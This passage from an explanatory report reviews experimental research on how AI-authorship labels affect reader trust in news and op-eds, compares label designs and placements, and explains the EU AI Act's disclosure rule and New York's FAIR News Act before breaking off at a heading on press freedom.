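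Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as more accurate than the originals, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their ratings by 0.21 points, which roughly cancelled that advantage.

Other researchers have found losses of similar size. Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier American experiment by Longoni and colleagues, in which an AI label on human-written headlines lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Altay and Gilardi also calculate that trust fell by 3.6 points in Toff and Simon's experiment. Three teams have therefore found small losses with different material, which makes a fluke unlikely. But labels don't always count against a text, at least when the software only fills in a template. Altay and Gilardi mention a Dutch experiment from before language models, in which journalists preferred articles labelled as human-written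 but other people tended to prefer those labelled as computer-written.

In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them the labelled headlines:

- **No definition:** the label lowered ratings, as before.
- **Editing:** a journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style. The label had no detectable effect.
- **First draft:** a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft. The label again had no detectable effect.
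- **Full automation:** AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article. The label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition.

Participants responded similarly when the label had no definition and when it was defined as full automation, which suggests that people who see a bare label assume nobody supervised the AI. When Altay and Gilardi asked participants what the label meant, the interpretation participants agreed with most strongly was that AI had written the whole article.

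The result for first drafts suggests that publishers like PennLive may lose little trust by disclosing that AI drafted their weather reports. But when Altay and Gilardi looked at Americans alone, only the editing definition reliably reduced the loss. Their participants also had to answer a question about the definition before seeing any headlines, so they understood it better than someone who skims a note at the end of a weather report.

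### When a person admits to using AI

Readers of a guest essay must decide whether to trust the writer as well as the publication. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied trust in people and companies that disclose AI use, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms disclosed it in their advertisements (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

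In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann also tested softer disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. Trust in the person who disclosed using AI still fell each time. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly, but their trust still fell.

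These results seem to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's, where the loss disappeared if AI had only edited the text. This may be because people expect a professor or designer to do the work personally, but mostly want a headline to be true. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tested this kind of explanation. After a disclosure, participants saw a person's way of working as less typical, the person as less committed to the job, and the work as less authentic, which helped explain the fall in trust. The same two researchers found this pattern again in a replication experiment. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins provide independent support from an experiment with 547 people, in which messages suffered an "AI penalty" whether AI had written all of the text or only assisted with it.

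Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. People often cite this result as a practical reason to be honest, but it is one only if exposure is likely enough. If a writer loses twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing, hiding the AI use loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below 50%. Most undisclosed AI use in newspapers has probably never been exposed, so a guest who writes one op-ed may well keep more trust by staying silent.

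The risk of exposure grows each time a publisher hides AI use. If each of 100 unlabelled articles has an independent 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one will be is about 63%, and readers may then doubt the other 99. Schilke and Reimann argue in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* that the threat of exposure can persuade people to follow a disclosure policy if an organisation enforces it strictly, with tools such as AI detectors, but few newspapers seem to do that.

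### Persuasion, news and personal letters

The kind of writing also matters. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the supposed writers of 18 short texts across six kinds of writing. After each text, the researchers told the reader that AI had generated or edited a randomly chosen percentage of it, from 0% to 100%, and highlighted those sentences. The reader then rated the writer again. In fact, GPT-4o had generated all the texts.

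The writer's ratings fell further as the percentage rose. Nakano and colleagues compared the other kinds of writing with descriptive texts, such as a news report on a natural disaster, an encyclopedia entry about an animal and instructions for equipment. In the baseline case of their statistical model, writers of descriptive texts lost 4.7 points of trustworthiness on a scale from −18 to 18. Writers of persuasive texts lost almost exactly as much, and writers of personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, lost about 6.7.

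Ratings of competence followed a different pattern, falling by 3.9 points for descriptive writing but by only about 2.4 for persuasive writing. Nakano and colleagues write that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in persuasion, which is misleading because their coefficients show a smaller loss and no gain in this baseline case.

The readers' comments help explain the ratings. For descriptive texts, the most common complaint was that the author now seemed less credible or expert. One reader said it was "unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". For persuasive texts, readers more often objected that AI was inappropriate or that the writing had lost its sincerity. Some of those objections don't apply to op-eds, because the persuasive texts included an apology letter as well as a campaign speech and a comment on a news article. Nakano and colleagues also didn't report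 a separate result for the disaster story, so their study provides little evidence about news in particular.

Their method probably made the losses larger. Readers first formed an opinion of a human author and then learned that AI had been involved, which is more like discovering hidden AI use than seeing a label at the top of an article. Being asked the same questions twice may also have suggested to them that their answers should change. But some readers thought better of an author after learning that AI had written none of the text. If AI writing becomes common, a label saying that a person wrote an article may become valuable.

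### Do labels make arguments less persuasive?

A reader can think less of a writer and still accept the argument. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people changed their minds after reading AI-written messages in favour of four policies. Most people hadn't thought much about these policies, which included importing drugs and letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. According to Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, GPT-4o wrote the messages and the survey took place in July 2024.

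The 1,601 American participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. Roughly a third were told that an expert AI model had written the message, a third were told that a human policy expert had, and a third were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The AI label didn't detectably change this increase compared with the human label or no label, even though nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The AI label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

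The experiment could have missed a small effect. The AI label might plausibly have reduced the gain in support by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the message's effect, and by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label. Older participants did respond less to the message when it had the AI label than when it had the human one, by about 3 points. Gallegos and colleagues also described the model as an "expert", which is more flattering than any label a newspaper is likely to use.

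Other research is less clear. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. The review also reports that people who learned AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Gallegos and colleagues directly measured changes in people's own opinions, which are different from their judgements of whether an argument is persuasive.

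### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people judged | What they learned about the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | An invented news outlet and its article | It generated the article autonomously | Trust in the outlet fell from 5.9 to 5.5; accuracy and fairness ratings didn't change |
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines without an outlet | It generated the headline | Ratings fell by about 3 points in 100, but not detectably if AI only edited or drafted |
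| Schilke and Reimann | People and firms | They had used it in their work | Trust fell by 16% to 20% in three examples |
| Nakano and colleagues | An invented author | It produced 0% to 100% of the text | Ratings fell further as the percentage rose |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A policy | An "expert" model wrote the argument | No detectable change in persuasion |

The percentages in the table aren't comparable because each team used its own scale. But the loss of trust seems clearest when people judge whoever used the AI, and weaker when they judge a complete text. Toff and Simon found no change in the perceived accuracy of a whole article, and Gallegos and colleagues found none for an argument, but Altay and Gilardi did find one for headlines. People who see only a headline may rely more on the label.

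Readers' stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 40 people, found that readers checked an article's sources more often after a one-line disclosure of AI use, even though their stated trust had not fallen.

None of these experiments measured how regular readers of a real newspaper respond when it starts labelling articles. An established paper's reputation might protect it, because the Reuters Institute found in 2025 that many people expect large differences in how responsibly news outlets will use AI. Or its readers might feel more let down. The results for "Intelligent Press" can't show which would happen, or whether a fall of 0.4 points would lead anyone to cancel a subscription.

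Most of the evidence comes from 2023 to 2025, when fewer people used AI. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI reacted less negatively to it, so the loss of trust may shrink as people become familiar with the technology. But Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among frequent users, and they say it is unclear whether the effect will fade.

### Is the loss of trust a mistake?

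Readers can consistently want AI labels and trust labelled articles less, just as people who avoid an ingredient want food labels to list it. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants expected that an AI label would make a headline seem less true to them, and a large majority still wanted labels. The dilemma is mainly the publisher's, because it loses trust by telling readers something they want to know.

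Readers can have good reason to trust a text less when it is labelled as AI-written, because outside the laboratory the label can carry real information about how a publisher made it. Most of these experiments used identical labelled and unlabelled texts to isolate the label's effect, so a loss of trust doesn't by itself show that readers are prejudiced. Suppose 2% of the articles a newspaper's staff write contain a serious error, compared with 6% of those a model writes without review. A reader who can't check the facts should be slightly less confident in every article of the second kind, including the 94% that have no serious error. For the same reason, a label can reasonably lower belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

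None of these experiments measured how many more errors AI-written articles contain than human-written ones, so they can't show whether readers lower their trust by the right amount. CNET's audit doesn't allow that comparison either, because it covered only AI-drafted explainers.

Readers seem to make a mistake when they take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that nobody supervised the AI. Altay and Gilardi note that the major news organisations generally use AI under human supervision, so readers who see the label on one of their articles may trust it less than it deserves. Their reasoning is sound, but the label doesn't tell them whether a person supervised the AI. If an outlet did publish the article without review, the same loss of trust would be justified.

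The loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann found when people disclosed using AI for proofreading is harder to justify, because correcting a columnist's spelling changes neither her facts nor her opinions. But readers can't verify that AI did nothing more, and people who have used it heavily have a motive to call it proofreading. Readers may therefore be partly distrusting the claim that AI only proofread the text, rather than the proofreading itself.

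Readers have better reason to care about AI in a news report than in an argument. They have to rely on the reporter to know that a council voted seven to four to close a library, but they can judge the reasoning in an argument for keeping it open, whoever wrote it. This may partly explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that AI labels had no effect on persuasion, although the messages in their study also contained facts that participants had to take on trust. An op-ed usually depends on both reasoning and trust. When an investor writes about the bond market, readers can assess his logic, but they also rely on his experience and on his having thought the matter through, so an AI label gives them a reason to ask how much of the thinking he did himself.

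## Can the wording or placement of a label prevent the loss of trust?

A publisher can choose how much a label explains and where to put it. Better wording may help, since Altay and Gilardi detected no loss of trust in headlines when they explained that AI had only edited the article or written a first draft. Two later projects tested shorter and longer notices on whole articles, and their results seem to conflict.

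### A survey of readers at ten newsrooms

Trusting News worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that already used AI regularly. The newsrooms used a template to write labels for real stories, and most explained that a journalist had reviewed the AI's work. Each label ended with an invitation to take a survey. According to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, 42% of respondents were less likely to trust the story after seeing the label, and 30% were more likely.

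Those figures don't describe news readers in general. People chose whether to respond, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to do so. About 80% of respondents had a university degree, and 30% thought news organisations should never use AI. The survey also had no comparison group. It asked readers how the label had changed their trust, so the answers are their own estimates of the effect, not measurements of it. Trusting News has wrongly described the 42% as a majority.

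Readers viewed the labels themselves more favorably. Nearly half felt positive about the information they got, while 32% felt negative. Many still wanted to know more about how and why the newsroom had used AI and who had checked the result.

### Two controlled experiments

Trusting News also ran two experiments with Benjamin Toff, who had tested labels on the invented "Intelligent Press" with Simon. In the first, 3,995 people read a story from another invented outlet. In the second, 2,008 people read a real story from USA Today or Swiss Info, under the outlet's name. Some readers in each experiment saw no label, so the researchers could measure a label's effect directly.

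| AI use in the label | Experiment | Trust in the outlet, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews | First | Small fall |
| Analysing documents | First | Small fall |
| Writing a first draft that a person edited | First | Fall that could be due to chance |
| Summarising the story | Second | Fall that could be due to chance |
| Translating the story | Second | Practically no difference |

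These results don't show that readers mind AI transcribing an interview more than AI drafting the story, which would be odd. The losses of trust may have been similar in size, with only some clear enough to rule out chance. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested disclosures of specific tasks on 683 people and found that every disclosure lowered trust, though by different amounts.

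The smaller losses in the second experiment are encouraging but hard to explain. Readers saw a real outlet's name, the AI uses were probably less controversial, and every label was detailed and linked to the outlet's AI policy. Because these conditions all changed at once, the experiment can't show that a policy link protects trust.

The first experiment tested wording more directly. The shortest label said only that the outlet had used AI. Longer labels added how the outlet had used it, then that a person had reviewed the work, and finally why the outlet had used AI. The more a label explained, the more confidence readers had in the outlet and the more comfortable they felt with the label. But confidence was highest among people who saw no label or a label saying that no AI was used. A fuller explanation therefore recovered only some of the trust lost with the shortest label.

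The explanation mainly helped people who generally trusted the news. They also lost the most confidence when they learned about the AI. People who distrusted the news had low confidence whichever label they saw.

### One line or a paragraph

Prajod and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about detailed notices. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and gave them short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly changed or largely written from published reports. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. One group then read eight with a one-line notice, and the other read eight with a detailed one.

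The one-line notice on a largely AI-written article read, "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed notice described the tool as "responsible for drafting substantial portions of the content" and said human editors had reviewed the final version. It also mentioned the outlet's principles and gave an email address for reporting errors.

Six of the 40 people didn't notice or read the notice in at least one session, even though it stood at the top of each article and the researchers had told them to read it. The results cover the other 34:

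| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Checked an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Detailed notices lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. They also seemed to make people less willing to subscribe, although the overall drop fell just short of statistical significance. The drop was clearer when AI had written most of the article, with only 22% willing to subscribe.

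The rise in source-checking is harder to interpret. People had to use a token to see an article's source, and they believed they had a limited number. Some may have saved tokens during the first session, when there were no notices, and used them later. Eight people said they used a token because they had reached the last article. More people gave interest in the topic (22) than trust (19) as a reason for checking a source, so checking isn't necessarily a sign of suspicion.

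When the researchers showed everyone both kinds of notice, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed one. They liked knowing that a person had approved the article and where to report errors. But some expected people to skip a notice that long, much as they accept website cookies without reading the terms.

### Why the two results differ

A detailed AI label did not earn an outlet clearly more trust than no label in either experiment. The results differ on whether a long label does better or worse than a short one, but the short labels were quite different. Trusting News' shortest label gave no indication of what AI had done, so readers could imagine the worst. Prajod and colleagues' one-line notices indicated whether AI had edited the article or largely written it. That put them closer to the middle of Trusting News' range and left less for a longer label to clarify.

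The longer notices also revealed more AI use. For a lightly changed article, the one-line notice mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed one listed "content structuring, language refinement, and fact-check suggestions". Someone who didn't mind AI editing could easily mind AI helping with fact-checking. So the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer explanation from the effect of learning about more uses of AI.

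The samples and questions differed too. Trusting News tested thousands of Americans, while Prajod and colleagues tested 34 people, most of them aged 25 to 34. All 34 had used AI tools, and almost all assumed that newsrooms did, so a short notice may have only confirmed what they already believed. Trusting News asked about confidence in the outlet and comfort with the label, whereas Prajod and colleagues asked whether the reporting was fair, unbiased and accurate, and whether people would subscribe.

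Trusting News' result is the better guide to ordinary readers because its sample was more than 100 times as large. But the smaller study is a useful warning that details about how AI was used reassure readers only if they find that use acceptable. An outlet that lets AI check its facts may lose more trust by explaining this clearly, and readers would have good reason to react that way.

### Milder words for AI use

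Publishers can also choose a gentler word than "generated". Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider showed 415 people a short fashion story labelled "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". People found the story least credible when the label was "AI-generated" and most credible when it was "AI-influenced". The wording made no detectable difference to how credible they found the publisher.

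Every participant saw one of the three labels, so the experiment can't show whether "AI-influenced" avoids a loss of trust or only reduces it. The labels also imply different amounts of AI use, and readers were right to treat them differently. A newspaper that called a model's draft "AI-influenced" might keep more trust, but only by misleading readers about who wrote the article.

### Labels that readers miss

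In Trusting News' second experiment, more than 80% of readers noticed a label at the bottom of the article or in a sidebar. Only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over part of the page, and this fell to 26% for translated stories. Longer labels were easier to notice, which is a practical reason to include some detail.

Trusting News suggests that a disclosure that readers have to click to see could be a "happy medium", because it would be available without attracting unwanted attention. This is a poor reason to hide a label. If trust stays high because most people never see the disclosure, the publisher hasn't informed most of its readers. The experiment also doesn't show that hidden labels preserve trust, since the reported results compare how many people noticed each label but not how much each label reduced trust.

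Readers disagree about where a label should go. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people several kinds of disclosure and then interviewed them. Fifteen wanted the disclosure at the start of the article so that they would know about the AI before reading. Eleven preferred the end, some because an early notice would distract from the article.

Timing may matter more than those preferences suggest. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, an AI byline at the start had no significant effect on credibility, but revealing concealed AI use later lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a study of public health messages with 1,500 people, reports a trade-off. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible and reduced recall by 17%, but it protected the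 institution's credibility. Disclosing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source.

Both reports are short conference summaries. A visible note at the end of an article doesn't conceal the use of AI, but a reader who reaches the last paragraph before learning that AI wrote the article may feel deceived. It is therefore safer to put the label at the start of an article that AI drafted.

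### Other ways to disclose AI use

Many of Prajod and colleagues' participants wanted a short notice with more detail available through a link or icon. Eight of the 11 who preferred the one-line version suggested something like this. This design handles the problem of length well if the most important fact stays visible. USA Today puts the words "AI-assisted summary" on its lists of key points, with an icon that opens a fuller explanation, so readers who ignore the icon still learn that AI was involved. Replacing the visible words with an icon would be worse, since nine of the 32 people in Kusters and colleagues' study overlooked details that appeared only when they moved the cursor.

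A list of sources has better experimental support, because in Toff and Simon's study it largely offset the label's effect on trust. But readers couldn't learn from such a list whether AI had changed what an interviewee meant.

In a later paper, Prajod illustrates several other designs that the participants suggested, including a bar showing the proportions of human and AI work. A figure such as "30% AI" is less precise than it looks, because it could refer to words, tasks or hours. If a reporter conducts every interview and a model writes every sentence, the article is 100% AI when measured by sentences and 0% AI when measured by interviews, and neither number describes how the newspaper made it.

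Timelines showing how an article was written can also mislead readers about how much of the work AI did. Kusters and colleagues compared a text notice, a chatbot that answered questions about the article, and two timelines, one arranged by who did the work and the other by task. For mostly human-written articles, the timeline arranged by who did the work made AI's part seem larger than the other designs did. For mostly AI-written articles, the timeline arranged by task made the human part seem larger than the text notice or chatbot did. Readers found the timelines clearer than the chatbot, and one reader thought the text notice looked "like a legal disclaimer". The researchers didn't test whether any of the designs preserved trust.

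A statement covering the whole outlet suits routine tasks such as spelling correction better than drafting, which varies by article. Another suggestion was a stamp certifying responsible AI use, similar to the mark on organic food. Such a stamp would mean little unless someone independent inspected newsrooms.

Prajod also warns that long notices could become a "dark pattern", a design that works against the people using it. Readers might see a block of text, assume the outlet was being open with them and scroll past. No study has tested this, but the comparisons with cookie notices make it plausible.

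### What readers infer from a missing label

A label can also affect how readers see the articles around it. If a newspaper labels some of its AI-written articles, readers may assume that people wrote all the others. Fact-checking labels had a similar effect in a 2020 experiment, where warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines that had no warning, including false ones.

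*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, found a similar effect with AI labels on pictures. In the experiment, 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with images that AI had created or altered. People who saw labels on three of the six AI images rated the unlabelled images about 0.02 more authentic, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who saw no labels. The labels lowered ratings of the labelled images by about 0.09.

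The effect was small and clear only for the real photographs. For the unlabelled AI images, the increase was about half as large and could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that unlabelled AI content gains undeserved credibility.

Larger studies make the risk more believable. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a survey experiment with more than 1,300 people, found a more harmful side effect, which was that labelling some images as AI-made made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. They seem to have treated "not made by AI" as a sign that the claim was true.

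These studies used pictures, so the effect may be different for articles. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises one experiment on text, which used human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. If news readers react in the same way, a label would lower trust most when only a few articles carry one, and less once labels became common.

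A missing label is informative only when publishers use labels consistently. Russell and colleagues' figures suggest that an unlabelled newspaper article deserves almost no extra trust. They imply that about 91 of every 1,000 articles contain AI text, and that only about three of those 91 disclose it. Of the 997 unlabelled articles, about 88 still contain AI text, which is 8.8% compared with 9.1% overall. If newspapers labelled nine-tenths of the articles that contain AI text, the share among unlabelled articles would fall to about 1%.

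Explaining that labels are incomplete may not solve the problem. In the research on warnings, unlabelled items still gained credibility after researchers explained their labelling policy to participants.

It might help to label stories written without AI "no AI used" instead of leaving them unlabeled. In the 2020 experiment, marking some true headlines as "verified" removed the extra belief in unmarked ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that "human-made" labels could do the same for AI. But in its first experiment, Trusting News put a false "no AI used" label on a story it had drafted with AI, and confidence in the outlet among readers who saw that label was among the highest in the experiment.

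Readers can't verify such a claim, and an honest newspaper may find it hard to make. A reporter could write every sentence herself after using AI to transcribe an interview, or quote a statement that an official's chatbot wrote. A newsroom can more easily defend the narrower claim that "a person wrote this article."

### Three labels for one article

Suppose that a reporter attends the council's vote to close a library and interviews two residents. A model writes the article from her notes, and an editor checks the vote and the budget figures against the minutes. The newspaper could describe this in several ways:

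| Label | What readers learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Produced with AI assistance." | That AI was involved | Who wrote the article and whether anyone checked it |
| "AI wrote this article from our reporter's notes. An editor checked it." | Where the wording and facts came from, and that a person reviewed them | What the editor checked |
| "Our reporter attended the meeting and interviewed two residents. AI wrote the article from her notes. An editor checked the vote and budget figures against the minutes, linked below, but did not check the quotations against a recording." | Who did each part of the work and which facts the editor checked | Which AI tool the newspaper used and what the model omitted from the notes |

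The label "Produced with AI assistance" is the easiest to apply to every article but the least useful. The second label is almost as short and corrects the assumption that no person was involved, so it would work well at the top of the article.

The longest label gives readers a reason to trust the vote more than the quotations. Trusting News' template in *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* also has a space for the benefits of using AI, such as covering more stories. Readers can't use that information to judge the article, though it may interest some of them. The newspaper would do better to use the space to say what the editor checked. It could put the full account at the end of the article and link to it from the short label.

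## When does the law require disclosure?

Since August 2, 2026, publishers in the European Union have had to label some AI-generated text, but not text that a person has properly reviewed. A European newspaper could probably run the library article without any of the three labels, because an editor checked its main facts. New York's legislature has passed a bill under which the need for a label would depend instead on an article's copyright status.

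### Which text the European rule covers

The European rule is in Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The EU's executive explains how it reads the rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. In the Commission's reading, the rule covers AI-generated text that meets three conditions:

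1. A fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, free or behind a paywall. A private letter or a company's internal newsletter doesn't count.
2. Its purpose is to inform the public, which includes communicating opinions as well as facts.
3. It concerns a matter of public interest, such as politics, public services, health, the environment, or an economic or cultural development that people may want to debate. Local matters count too.

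Op-eds meet the second condition. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or news summaries that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked for them.

Article 50(4) also covers text that AI has "manipulated", even if AI changed only part of an article. It has no exemption for standard editing, unlike the separate rule that requires AI companies to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. A publisher that has AI rewrite a reporter's paragraphs must therefore either label the article or qualify for the exemption for reviewed text.

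### Who has to disclose

The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. When a reporter uses AI at work, the deployer is the newspaper, as it is when a freelancer works on the newspaper's behalf and under its control. A company that only distributes other people's text isn't a deployer, so Substack wouldn't have to label its writers' newsletters. The Commission does encourage such companies to preserve any labels.

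This scheme is harder to apply to guest essays because a newspaper has no authority over a guest's use of ChatGPT. For an op-ed like Stanley Druckenmiller's, the deployer would probably be the writer, and the newspaper's editing might then exempt the essay from the labeling requirement.

Publishers outside the EU have the same duty if they expect people in the EU to read their AI text, but not if it reaches the EU through channels they couldn't foresee or control.

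### The exemption for reviewed text

Publishers don't need to label AI-written text if they meet two conditions. First, a person must have reviewed the text or an editor must have exercised control over it. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, which the Commission defines as ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission adds that readers should be able to find out easily who holds this responsibility and how to contact them.

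The review must cover the substance of the text, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. Neither is having a review policy or passing the draft to a second AI system. A reviewer needs relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least check the facts. An editor must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor approves an article, the exemption no longer applies.

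Politico's live summaries, which nobody edited, would have needed a label under this rule. CNET's AI-drafted explainers might not have, despite their many errors, because editors can review a text seriously and still miss mistakes.

The exemption also means that readers can't treat a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the article. *AI-generated journalism*, a study of Article 50 and news readers published before the rule took effect, argued that the rule leaves many uncertainties and risks doing too little to protect readers from manipulation. That criticism is convincing if labels are meant to tell readers who wrote the words, which many want to know, but weaker if they are meant to warn readers about text that nobody has checked. The exemption also gives publishers an extra reason to check facts, since doing so can spare them a label that may reduce readers' trust.

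### When the rule took effect and how publishers can comply

The EU amended the AI Act before the rule took effect but didn't change the date for publishers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, only AI companies got more time. They had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. Publishers can't use those marks in place of a label, because readers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

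Articles published before August 2 don't need labels. If a model wrote an article in July and a newspaper published it in September, the rule applies.

When a label is necessary, the European Commission expects it at the start of the text, where readers will notice it. Publishers can't hide it in terms of use or under layers of menus. A disclosure that appears only when readers move the cursor over an icon would probably not be acceptable. PennLive's note at the end of its weather reports would probably come too late, but PennLive might not need one in Europe because its staff review the drafts.

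The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on June 10, 2026. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew it up. The part for deployers covers the design and placement of labels and cases involving human review, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It includes an EU icon in three variants, which is optional for publishers.

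Publishers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way, and regulators may ask them for more information. But media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption, so a newspaper whose editors already check everything has little need to sign.

### Three cases under the European rule

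The editor of the library article checked the vote and the budget figures but not the quotations. The Commission requires fact-checking without specifying how much, so the newspaper could reasonably claim the exemption. A regulator might reject that claim if one of the quotations turned out to be invented. If the newspaper used AI to shorten the article after the editor approved it, it would need to have an editor review the article again or add a label.

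An automated site that turns council minutes into articles without anyone reading them must label every article. It would still have to if it hired someone to correct the grammar. But some automated sites may fall outside the rule because of what they cover. For example, the casino stories that filled The Escapist under invented bylines might not count as informing the public on a matter of public interest.

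Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. A site with a turnover of €200,000 would face a fine of at most €6,000, which may not deter an owner who earns more by passing off AI text as human writing. National authorities can act on complaints from the public, but they would first have to find out who runs the site.

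An individual newsletter writer's duty to disclose depends on whether the writer is acting professionally. Someone who writes about local politics as a hobby has no such duty, however many readers they have. Someone who regularly earns money from subscriptions does, and a consultant whose free newsletter brings in clients probably does too.

A professional newsletter writer can qualify for the exemption by checking the text and taking responsibility for it, because the law allows one person to do both. But the writer needs to know the subject. The Commission's examples of text that doesn't qualify include an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that no competent person reviewed. A financial journalist could probably vouch for an AI draft about bond yields but not for one about cancer treatment.

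### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York Senate passed the FAIR News Act on June 4, 2026, and the Assembly passed it the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*. Governor Kathy Hochul must sign or veto it by December 31, according to Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), and she appears not to have decided yet. If she signs it, it will take effect 60 days later.

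The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require publishers to state conspicuously at the top of the page when news content was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. It covers news content that people can read in New York. Its definition of news media includes newspapers, websites and newsletters, with no exception for amateurs. The state's attorney general could ask a court to order a publisher to stop breaking the law, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

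The original bill required AI-generated content to carry a label and to be reviewed before publication by a human worker with the power to reject it. It also barred employers from using generative AI to replace news workers, as the New York State Senate's earlier text shows. Lawmakers dropped the review requirement and the ban on replacing workers, so the final bill requires only the label. Under the European rule, by contrast, a publisher that reviews the text doesn't have to label it.

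The final bill also exempts any content that is eligible for copyright registration. In *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert explains that American copyright doesn't protect works generated entirely by AI, because they have no human author, but a larger work can qualify even if it includes AI-generated passages. He thinks the exemption could cover many news stories written with some help from AI. The New York State Broadcasters Association, which opposes the bill, reaches a similar conclusion about broadcasting in its *NY Legislative Update* and says the law's practical effect "may be minimal".

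Copyright is a poor test of whether readers need a label, because it depends on human creativity, not accuracy. Suppose an editor checks every fact in an AI-written report on the library vote and finds nothing to change. The report might need a label in New York, since no person wrote any of it, but it wouldn't need one in the EU. If a reporter wrote half of the article, AI wrote the rest and nobody checked it, the article could be exempt in New York but need a label in the EU.

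Another New York bill would ban newspapers and magazines made wholly or partly with AI "without significant human oversight", according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08451*. On November 20, Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have required AI companies to warn users that their systems' answers may be inaccurate. She objected that it covered every generative AI system regardless of context and might violate free-speech protections, according to Campbell (2026), *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news media, but her constitutional concern may apply to it even more because the US Constitution protects the press especially strongly.

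### Would a compulsory label violate press freedom?

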